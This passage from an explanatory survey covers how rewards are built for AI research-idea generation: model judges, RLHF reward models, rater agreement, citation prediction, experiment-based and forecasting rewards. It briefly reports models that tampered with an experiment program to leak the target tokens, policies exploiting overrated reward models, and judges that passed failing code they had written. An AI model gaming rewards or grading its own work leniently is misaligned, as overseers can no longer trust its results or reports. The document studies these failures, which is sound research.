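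That result rests on only fifty cases and two experts, and it may not hold for today's models. But recent model judges don't agree with each other either. In *rTaste* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol searched the preprint server arXiv and classified 415 proposed experiments. Claude called 387 of them distinct from existing work, and GPT called 298 distinct. Their agreement was 0.27 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

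### Why a second model misses the same errors

A judge trained on the same text as the policy will often lack the same facts and have the same misconceptions. Two models trained on mid-century medical writing would both give stress as the cause of ulcers, so their agreement would be almost no evidence that the claim is true.

Many studies report *self-preference*, in which a model acting as a judge is too generous to its own outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) looked for it in tasks with objective criteria, such as whether a program passes a given test. GPT-5's verdicts on programs were 97% accurate overall. But when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to say it had passed if GPT-5 had written the program as it was if an unrelated model had. This was the most extreme ratio, and most of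 the others were below 2. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even without knowing who had written it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most of this self-preference has little to do with authorship. A judge that got a question wrong is likely to be unsure about it, whichever model's answer it is grading. They therefore replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges favoured these answers almost as much as their own. This accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant.

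This is an important correction to the explanation of the model's behaviour, but it doesn't make the judge much more suitable as a reward. If a model approves a false claim because it can't recognise the error, training reinforces the claim just as it would if the model favoured its own work.

Using another company's model as the critic helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

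Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how much such similarity matters. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which two models accept false claims, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The rate at which both accept the same false claim is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, 4% of false claims get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% do. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2%, whereas keeping it at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

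Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations for pairs of open models from the same family and from different families, using one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activations. Shared acceptance of false claims was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another method, it was slightly higher across families than within them. So a model's own verdict on its work is worth avoiding, as Lu and colleagues found, but when choosing another model as judge, accuracy usually matters more than whether it comes from a different family.

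Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to expose some shared errors without an answer key. They asked models separately about opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. The test misses the error if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. A coherent but false philosophical position would pass for the same reason.

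Larger panels can still be useful. Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined 33 judge and reward models, weighting each by its estimated accuracy, which took very few labelled answers to estimate. Choosing among Llama 3.3 70B's answers this way gave an average accuracy of 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics tasks, about the same as o3-mini, a much stronger model. The method commonly assumes that judges' errors are independent once the right answer is fixed, so it would give too much weight to judges that share a misconception. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of grading model. It notes that unstated conventions among the human raters could be part of the cause, in which case some of the shared "errors" are disagreements with the raters.

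### Tools, retrieval and smaller questions

Criticism helps most when it uses information or a procedure that the model did not use while writing. For example, a critic can run a program to see whether it fails. In Pombal and colleagues' study, tests exposed every failure that GPT-5 had excused when reading its own code. In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can check a proof independently of the model's opinion, but someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the author intended.

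Retrieval, which means searching for relevant documents and adding them to the prompt, ought to do the same for novelty, but its record is mixed. A retrieval-based judge in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) had rank correlations of 0.69 and 0.58 with ICLR reviewers' scores for two kinds of novelty. The samples contrasted papers with high and low scores, which makes the task easier, and the reviews are probably in the judges' training data. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), a panel that also used retrieval reached 0.39 on 98 proposals, but the researchers had used the same proposals to choose its settings. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) gave six judges the abstracts of related papers. Two judges improved by 10.7 points on a mixture of human and generated ideas, and the other four barely changed or got worse. Changing the prompt's wording could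 have a much larger effect, and one such change lowered GPT-5.4's score by 37 points.

The best example of breaking criticism into smaller questions comes from work on proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They had mathematicians score sample proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1 and trained the verifier to predict those scores. But the verifier could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaw, so they trained another model, also on experts' scores, to check whether each alleged flaw existed and justified the score.

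The proof-writing model then received 76% of its reward for the proof and 24% for an accurate assessment of it, so admitting a mistake earned more reward than hiding it. After this training, rereading and revising did improve its proofs. With a large amount of computation, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) likewise found that even small models became much better at checking their own solutions after training on it.

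Shao and colleagues relied on the fact that confirming a flaw in a proof is easier than finding it. Once someone points to a division by zero, mathematicians agree that it is there and that the step fails. A critic can also check parts of a philosophical argument, such as whether a quotation is accurate or whether the conclusion follows from the premises. But when the critic objects to a premise, philosophers may all understand the objection and still disagree about whether it succeeds, so a judge model trained on their ratings learns from less consistent judgements than DeepSeek's verifier did.

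## How is human judgement turned into a reward?

DeepSeek's verifier learned to grade proofs from scores that mathematicians had given to a sample of them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback also trains a grader on human judgements, and it can be applied to any output that people can compare. Some evidence suggests that this can teach a model to write research ideas that a particular person likes, which is a more modest aim than writing ideas that turn out to be right.

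### From backflips to chatbots

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the method to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs. The researchers wanted behaviour that people can recognise but can't easily demonstrate or define, such as a backflip. A contractor watched two one- or two-second clips and picked the better one, which usually took three to five seconds. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions became the reward. People judged less than 1% of what the robots and programs did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach the backflip.

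*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using 64,832 comparisons. Raters preferred the trained model's summaries to those written by the posts' own authors 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. The study also tested likelihood as a measure of quality. When both summaries came from models trained on human feedback, people preferred the more probable one no more than half the time, while the reward models picked the preferred summary 62% of the time.

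Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to many kinds of requests, most of them from customers trying out early versions of InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the judgements. They preferred the finished model's outputs to those of a version of GPT-3 with more than 100 times as many weights.

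### The procedure

The details vary, but for language models there are usually five steps:

1. The policy writes several outputs for each prompt.
2. People compare, rank or rate them. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 comparisons.
3. Researchers take a copy of a language model, replace the layer that produces token probabilities with one that produces a single number, and train it to predict the judgements. This is the reward model.
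4. They freeze the reward model, so that its weights no longer change.
5. They train the policy to raise the reward model's score, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy.

The third step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952. If outputs A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

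$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Chess ratings work in the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Training the reward model means reducing a loss, which for a single comparison is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}})$$

Suppose the reward model gives one essay a 2 and another a 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first essay is about 0.73. If the rater prefers the first essay, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the rater prefers the second, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, with a push about 2.7 times as strong. Over many raters, the pushes balance when the predicted probability matches the share who chose the first essay. If 73 out of 100 chose it, the gap settles at about 1.

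Only differences between rewards affect the loss, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it. The fitted gap between a theoretical proposal and an experimental one is zero if raters have no preference, but also if half strongly prefer the first and half strongly prefer the second. The formula also predicts that raters will almost never choose the worse output when the gap is large enough. In practice they sometimes choose it by mistake, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time.

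In the last step, the full reward for an output y to a prompt x is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Averaged over the policy's outputs, the second term is the same penalty as in the sharpening formula above. If β is 0.1 and the policy has become ten times as likely to write an output as it was at the start, that output loses 0.23 points. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from settling on one kind of output and to keep outputs similar to those the reward model trained on. A reward model can give high scores to outputs that people dislike when those outputs are far from its training data.

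### How noisy are the ratings?

InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. To see what this implies, suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that each rater independently finds it with probability p. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73$$

This gives p ≈ 0.84. A majority of three raters is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 93%, and a majority of five is right about 97% of the time.

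The same assumptions help to interpret the reward model's accuracy. It correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the raters it had learned from. If 16% of those choices were wrong, a perfect judge would have matched only 84% of them, and the reward model would have picked the better output about 83% of the time, roughly as often as one rater. Ouyang and colleagues found that its accuracy fell only to 69.6% on raters whose choices it had not trained on.

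Research ideas are harder to agree on. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected over 6,000 comparisons of AI-written proposals from 105 computer scientists. When two or more judged the same pair, they agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time. In small pilots, agreement was 54% in biology and 56% in physics. With 56.8% agreement, the formula above gives one rater about a 68% chance of being right and a majority of three about 76%. It takes fifteen raters to reach 93%.

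That comparison is a little unfair to the computer scientists. Chen and colleagues allowed ties and counted each as half a vote, which pulls the agreement rate towards 50%. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was about 0.61 for the same judgements, which suggests more consensus. Experts also disagree when they give numerical scores. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) looked at experts' novelty scores for 98 ideas on a ten-point scale, and two experts came within a point of each other only 49.1% of the time. The most encouraging result comes from a very small sample. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), two experts agreed on the likely impact of 12 out of 15 pairs of proposals and on the originality of 13.

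The calculation also assumes that all comparisons are equally hard. Suppose instead that raters always agree on 46% of pairs, because one output is obviously better, and choose at random on the other 54%. They would still agree 73% of the time, but a majority of three would be no better than a single rater, because three random choices are no more informative than one. Real comparisons presumably lie between these two cases, so extra raters will help less than the formula predicts.

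Noise in the votes matters less when they are used to rank systems. Chen and colleagues ranked 24 AI systems this way, and rankings based on a random half of the raters had an average correlation of 0.98 with the original. Thousands of unreliable votes can establish which system tends to write better proposals, but they are much less useful for choosing the better of two proposals for the same project, as GRPO requires.

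### Why shared bias does not average out

More raters help only if they make different mistakes. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an early project in which models learned to copy whole sentences from the original text because raters preferred summaries that did so. OpenAI had only asked the raters to make sure that the summaries were accurate, and copying is a safe way to be accurate.

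If every rater makes the same mistake on 10% of comparisons, a majority vote gets that 10% wrong whether there are three raters or three hundred. Shared mistakes also raise the agreement rate, so a team with a strong common bias can look more reliable than a team without one. In the later summarisation work, Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters and gave them regular feedback, until raters and researchers agreed 77% of the time. Such training brings the raters' biases closer to the researchers' own. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure aligns the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people".

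A reward model can also exaggerate a bias, such as a preference for longer text. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit made a summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. Length may also affect how experts judge research ideas. When two systems in Chen and colleagues' study were about equally strong, experts chose the longer proposal 53% to 59% of the time, although the longer proposal may be better if the extra words describe the method.

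Reward models for chatbots are a poor substitute for ones trained on research ideas. *IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general-purpose reward models on pairs of ideas, one from an accepted conference paper and one from a rejected paper. All eight picked the accepted paper's idea between 48% and 52% of the time, about as often as guessing would. On 50 pairs that set a human-written idea against a generated one, the models matched experts' preferences only 8% to 41% of the time, because they favoured the generated ideas.

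Xin and colleagues then trained their own reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss on 19,670 pairs of ideas, built automatically and partly from conference reviews. For each of 60 topics, the model chose the best of seven generated ideas. Excluding ties, two experts preferred its choice to the one made by GPT-5.5 in 63.3% of comparisons, which was not a statistically significant advantage. They preferred its choice to that of a general-purpose reward model in 81.6% of comparisons, which was significant.

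In a scientific field, the shared bias may be the prevailing theory. When most doctors blamed ulcers on stress, polling more doctors would not have corrected the mistake.

### Learning one researcher's taste

In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a separate reward model for each rater instead of averaging their ratings. They collected 400 research requests submitted to Hypogenic AI and used five language models to generate five ideas for each. Two PhD researchers rated all 2,000 ideas from −2 to 2 by how much they liked them, without knowing which model had written which. Even at two minutes an idea, this would have taken each of them about 67 hours. Three language models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) also scored each idea out of 100 on seven qualities, including novelty and feasibility.

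Each reward model started from Qwen3.8-27B and trained on one rater's scores for 320 of the requests. The main part of the loss extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to groups. It converts the ratings y of the ideas for one request into target probabilities,

$$p_j = \frac{e^{y_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{y_k/T}}, \quad T = 0.5$$

and trains the reward model's scores to produce the same probabilities. With only two ideas, rated 1 and 0, the target for the better-liked one would be 0.88. A smaller term keeps the scores close to the ratings themselves.

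Gu and colleagues tested every reward model against every rater's scores on the other 80 requests. The table shows how often each model ranked two ideas in the same order as the rater, excluding pairs the rater scored as equal or nearly equal.

| Rater to predict | Trained on Terra | Trained on Gemini | Trained on Haiku | Trained on PhD 1 | Trained on PhD 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | **77.4%** | 76.0% | 76.8% | 67.3% | 59.9% |
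| Gemini | 83.6% | **91.9%** | 91.3% | 71.1% | 60.3% |
| Haiku | 82.7% | 90.7% | **91.7%** | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| PhD 1 | 67.1% | 60.5% | 54.4% | **76.6%** | 74.7% |
| PhD 2 | 62.0% | 53.0% | 45.8% | 74.6% | **80.0%** |

The matched model is the most accurate in every row, but sometimes narrowly. PhD 1's own reward model beats PhD 2's by less than two points. Gu and colleagues used accuracy on these same 80 requests to choose which version of each model to keep, which gives the matched model a slight advantage. The gap between models trained on people's ratings and models trained on language models' ratings is much wider. Part of that gap may come from the inputs, since the models trained on language models' ratings also received a literature review, but it is still a reason not to use a language model's ratings in place of a researcher's.

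### The reward and its penalties

The policy was Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. It wrote eight ideas for each request and trained by GRPO on the reward

$$R = L - \sum_{d=1}^{5} \frac{4 - q_d}{4} - F - C$$

Here L is the reward model's prediction of how much the rater would like the idea. A judge model gives the idea a score q from 0 to 4 for each of five qualities: faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. The penalty for each quality is zero at a score of 4 and one point at a score of 0. F is a penalty of 2 points for a wrong format. C is a penalty for length, which is zero up to 2,000 characters and then rises steadily to 2 points at 4,000.

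Suppose an idea has a predicted liking of 1.2, quality scores of 3, 2, 3, 3 and 4, the right format and a length of 2,500 characters. The quality penalties total 1.25 and the length penalty is 0.5, so the reward is 1.2 − 1.25 − 0.5 = −0.55. A PhD researcher's ratings span 4 points, while the five quality penalties together span 5, so the judge model's penalties can outweigh the ratings of the researcher whose taste the policy is supposed to learn.

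Before the reward model scores an idea, another language model rewrites it in plain words, removing hype such as "revolutionary" and any certainty that the text doesn't support. This makes it harder for the policy to earn reward through persuasive wording. Gu and colleagues set the usual drift penalty to zero, so the rewriting and the other penalties were the main protection against the policy exploiting the reward model. That protection matters because the reward model scores 384 new ideas in each update, and by the sixth update it has scored more ideas than the researcher ever rated.

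One request was for ideas on "synthesizing LLM tool learning environments", meaning simulated settings in which language models practise using software tools. Before training, the policy proposed a framework for generating environments that change over time and contain several agents. After training on Haiku's taste, it proposed comparing environments where explicit rules determine what each action changes with environments where a language model generates the consequences. The predicted score rose from 3.27 to 4.64 on a scale of 0 to 7. The second idea is narrower and easier to test, but nobody has run the experiment to find out whether the result is informative.

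### Did the raters prefer the results?

Each rater then chose between ideas from the policy trained on their own taste and ideas from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, without knowing which was which. PhD 1 preferred the trained policy's idea in 19 of 30 pairs (63.3%) and PhD 2 in 17 of 30 (56.7%). Random choices would produce results at least this high about 10% and 29% of the time, respectively. These 60 choices are the only human evidence that people prefer the trained policies' ideas, and they are compatible with no improvement over GPT-4.1.

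Each language model judged 76 pairs. They preferred the trained policies in 60.5% of pairs (Terra), 68.4% (Gemini) and 56.6% (Haiku). Haiku's policy had the largest rise in predicted score but the lowest win rate, so the rise in score was a poor guide to the size of the real gain.

The evidence is stronger for the comparison with the untrained Qwen3-8B. Terra preferred its own policy's idea to the untrained model's in 60 of 76 pairs. It did so equally often when the untrained model wrote eight ideas and Terra's reward model picked the best, so training achieved more than selection did. But training also used the quality penalties, which turned out to be important, and selection did not.

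Gu and colleagues removed one component at a time and asked Terra to compare the results with the full version:

| Component removed | Full version preferred |
|---|---|
| Quality judge | 69 of 76 (90.8%) |
| Taste reward | 51 of 76 (67.1%) |
| Neutral rewriting | 45 of 76 (59.2%) |

The taste reward, which was based on predictions of what Terra would like, helped. But removing the general quality judge did far more damage than removing the taste reward, even though Terra made the choices. Without the judge, the policy trained almost entirely on the taste reward, and Terra nearly always preferred the alternative, probably because the policy found ideas that the reward model overrated.

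Each of the three language models compared the policy trained on its own ratings with those trained on the other two models' ratings, to test whether the policies had learned individual tastes. The models preferred their own policies in 128 of 180 comparisons. The PhD researchers did not take part, so nobody knows whether PhD 1 would prefer the policy trained on PhD 1's ratings to the one trained on PhD 2's. The difference might be small, since the researchers' reward models predicted each other's ratings fairly well.

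Even a perfect version of this reward would measure only how much one person likes an idea after reading it. A researcher can like an idea that is false, has already been published, or fails in the first week of experiments, and the reward model will learn to score similar ideas highly. The penalties for poor novelty and feasibility are meant to catch some of these cases, but they rely on a language model's opinion, and Gu and colleagues say its reliability needs further study. They also point out that assessing the ideas' scientific impact would require carrying out the proposed studies.

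## Can citations, experiments or later events replace human ratings?

A researcher had to rate 2,000 ideas to train each of TIGER's human-based reward models, and each model could predict only that researcher's taste. Citation counts, experimental results and the outcomes of predictions provide signals about research without anyone having to rate it. Citations are the most plentiful of these signals but the least reliable guide to truth. Experiments and later events are much better guides, but somebody has to pay for the experiment or wait for the event.

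### Predicting citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a judge model to predict which of two papers had more citations. They started with 2.1 million arXiv papers published up to 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date. They kept a pair if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. Counts of 100 and 80, for example, would not qualify because they differ by only 20%. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

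The judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, reasons in writing and picks one. It trains with GRPO, receiving a reward of 1 for a correct pick and 0 for a wrong one. The judge's own reward is verifiable because the citation counts are on record. The table gives results for the judge trained from Qwen3-30B.

| What the judge had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
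|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers from the training period | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at the ICLR conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Altmetric scores, which measure online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

A version trained only on computer science also improved in other fields, from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics and from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics.

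Tong and colleagues showed the judge every pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the judge was right both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25%, and always picking the first paper would score zero. The smallest model scored 5.3% before training, so it must have been choosing mostly by position. Part of its improvement may come from learning to answer consistently rather than from learning about papers. GPT-5.4, without this training, scored 81.6% on the first test, a point below the trained judge.

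### A tournament between ideas

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge, with 4 billion weights, as the reward model for a policy that proposes research. The policy reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. The judge compares every idea in a group of G with every other, and the reward for idea i is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

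$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \ne i} s(i,j)$$

Here s(i,j) is 1 if idea i beats idea j and 0 otherwise. Four ideas need six comparisons. Suppose A beats all the others, B beats C and D, and C beats D:

| Idea | Wins | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | +1.34 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| C | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | −1.34 |

The judge's preferences can also be circular. If C beat A and the other results stayed the same, A, B and C would each win twice. Each would get a reward of 0.67 and an advantage of +0.58, while D's advantage would be −1.73.

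The tournament prevents a grader from giving every idea the same score, such as 7 out of 10, because six wins can't be divided equally among four ideas. But it also gives unequal rewards even when all four ideas are equally good. The average reward is always 0.5, so four brilliant ideas earn the same total as four worthless ones, and the reward curve can't show whether the policy is improving.

Tong and colleagues measured improvement by having GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro vote on which of two ideas had the higher potential impact. The trained 30-billion-parameter policy beat its starting version 81.5% of the time on 200 papers from the training period and 83.0% of the time on 200 later ones. A policy trained with the same small judge as its reward model, but before that judge was trained on citations, still won 73.0% and 70.5% of the time. A policy that had not improved would win about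 50% of the time, so roughly two-thirds of the gain came from a reward model that had never trained on citation counts.

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that every grader in this evaluation was a language model and that nobody carried out any of the ideas. Using only model graders is a concern because Sinhahajari and colleagues' judge models often preferred generated research questions where experts preferred published ones. The win rates show that the policy learned to write ideas that other language models expect to be influential, but not that the ideas work.

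### Attention, delay and failed projects

People cite a paper because it is useful, but also because its topic is fashionable, its author is famous or its mistake is worth correcting. Tong and colleagues used two controls to address the objection that citations therefore measure attention. One used 541 pairs of papers linked to the same computer scientist and matched by subfield and date, and the other used 245 pairs on closely similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points, so the judge has learned more than which laboratories and topics are popular.

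The controls don't separate merit from attention, though, because two papers by the same person on the same topic can still differ in how catchy they are. Tong and colleagues treat the judge's success on Altmetric scores as a sign that it learned something general about scientific value, but one would expect the same result if citations and online mentions both follow attention.

Citations also take time to accumulate. The counts for the 2025 papers date from July 2026, about seven to nineteen months after publication, and Tong and colleagues accept that some papers become influential much later. For decades, a reward based on recent citations would probably have favoured work that blamed ulcers on stress and acid over a proposal that bacteria cause them.

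The last objection seems to me the most serious methodologically, and the tests on later papers address only part of it.

A new idea has no citations, so the reward has to be a prediction of them. The judge predicts well for papers that appeared after its starting model was released. But those are finished papers, whose abstracts usually report results, and most projects that failed never became papers. The judge has therefore learned to compare mostly successful projects, whereas training a policy requires predicting which of its untested ideas will fail.

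### What happens when people carry out the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how much ratings of an idea change once the experiments have been run. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from the earlier study in which experts had reviewed human and AI proposals. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated 24. All concerned new ways of prompting language models. The researchers could change experimental details but not the method, and spent an average of 103 hours on the work before writing a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the results from 1 to 10.

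| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before execution, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. After execution they scored lower on all four, but those differences were not statistically significant when each idea was counted once. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but much weaker evidence that the AI ideas were worse.

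Before execution, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. Afterwards they could see the results, along with missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. To save time and money, the researchers had also replaced the evaluations by human participants planned in six AI proposals with automatic ones, but leaving out those six did not change the conclusions. For most measures, an idea's score before execution correlated only weakly with its score afterwards, and for excitement about AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. These results count against any reward based on reading a proposal, although the study covered one narrow kind of research and a model that is now very old.

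The final scores were still human opinions, though much better informed ones. Producing 43 graded ideas took about 4,400 hours of work, while DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 512 graded outputs in every training step.

### Experiments as a reward

In machine learning, a computer can run many experiments without human help. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns a written idea into code, runs it and returns a reward, which is zero if the code fails to run. In one task, the idea had to improve how a small model was trained to solve mathematics problems, and the reward was that model's accuracy. In the other, it had to improve the training of a small language model within a 25-minute limit, and the reward rose as the model got better at predicting text.

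They used these rewards to train Qwen3-30B by GRPO. In the mathematics task, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343, but the best idea in each round did not clearly improve. In the other task, two simple changes accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas at the start and 119 at the end. The model's reasoning also became steadily shorter. Ideas that followed long reasoning more often failed to run, probably because they were more complicated.

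This happened even though the rewards came from real experiments, because GRPO reinforces ideas that score well on average. Suppose cautious ideas always score 0.50, while bold ideas score 0.70 one time in ten and zero otherwise. Bold ideas average 0.07, so training makes them rarer. A scientist who can make ten attempts and needs only one success might well prefer the bold ideas, since the chance of at least one success is about 65%.

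Si and colleagues also tried evolutionary search, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, puts successful earlier ideas into the prompt and asks for variations and new directions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this raised accuracy in the mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. In the other task, the search found a recipe that cut the time needed to reach a target level of performance from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record was 2.1 minutes. So the experimental results contained useful information that GRPO had not exploited. The experiments also had to be protected from reward hacking, because during early development models several times changed the program in a way that leaked the tokens it was supposed to predict.

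Cost is the other obstacle. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a modest training run that needs results for 25,600 proposals. At 45 hours per result on a modern GPU, the run would take 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost over $16 million. They instead gave GPT-6 Sol the records of 100 real experiments, had it predict how much each new proposal would help, and used the predictions as the reward for a smaller policy, Qwen3.8-27B. At three points in training, they ran some of the proposals with the highest predictions and added the true results to the records. In total, they used 200 real experiments to reward about 24,600 proposals.

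Lin and colleagues then tested the policy with real experiments on tasks it had not trained on. For standard language models, its average proposal reduced the prediction error by 0.017 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.0065 for GPT-6 Sol's proposals. Before training, the policy's average proposal increased the error by 0.008. Training also improved the best of every four proposals, although about 39% of the trained policy's proposals still made the model worse. The reward included a bonus for unusual approaches and ranked repeats below new ideas, which may have helped prevent the loss of variety that Si and colleagues found.

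The added experiments kept the predictor from becoming worse than guessing. With only the original 100 records, its accuracy at ranking pairs of proposals fell from 72% to 37% during training, whereas with regular additions it was still 61% at the end. In one case, the original predictor forecast a large gain from a change that actually did harm, and by step 64 that change made up 79% of the policy's training proposals for one family of models. After the first real results came in, its share fell to 8%.

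### Laboratory results

Experiments outside computing are harder to use in this way. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, describes biomedical feedback as sparse, delayed and noisy, and each test as slow, costly and only partly informative. For example, the Chinese technology site 机器之心 reports in *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026) that Claude generated 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours. A laboratory tested 211 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, and 17 met the target for binding.

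Laboratory measurements have worked as a reward for specialised models. *Functional alignment of protein language models via reinforcement learning* describes using measurements of how well proteins function to train models that write protein sequences. The method produced better variants in five protein families, including the brightest known versions of CreiLOV, a fluorescent protein. Brightness is an unusually convenient goal because an instrument can measure it and everyone agrees on what makes one protein brighter than another.

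General-purpose language models can use laboratory results without changing their weights. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) tested them on CRISPR screens, which switch off genes to find those that affect a cell's behaviour. All the language models chose better genes to test next when they could see earlier results, but a policy trained specifically to respond to such results did better still. In *LabApprentice* (2026), balances, cameras and other instruments check each step of a robot's work. These checks give much quicker feedback than the outcome of a whole experiment. They can show whether the robot weighed out the right amount of powder, but not whether the experiment was worth doing. The company Lila advertises a laboratory network that provides "real-world training rewards" for a scientific reasoning model.

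### Forecasts and the reward that arrives later

A forecast becomes verifiable once the event has happened or failed to happen. Suppose a model gives an event the probability p, and let o be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A suitable reward is

$$r = -(p - o)^2$$

This is the negative of the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 0.7 scores −0.21 on average, while 0.5 scores −0.25 and 1.0 scores −0.30. Scoring rules like this one, under which an honest probability scores highest on average, are called *proper*.

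GRPO can encourage overconfidence even when the scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities. Suppose a model makes two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9, for an event with a 70% chance. The 0.9 forecast scores slightly better if the event happens and much worse if it doesn't. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so the better forecast gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one gets −1, however large the difference between them. The 0.9 forecast therefore gets +1 seven times out of ten, and training favors it. Leaving out the division solves this problem.

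Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (*Future-as-Label*, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B to forecast events, using proper scoring rules as the reward and giving it only information from before each event. Its Brier score improved by 27% and its calibration error halved. It also beat Qwen3-235B, which is about seven times as large, on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The method needs no human raters. Using past events also avoids waiting for outcomes, provided those outcomes haven't leaked into the model's training data or the information it is given.

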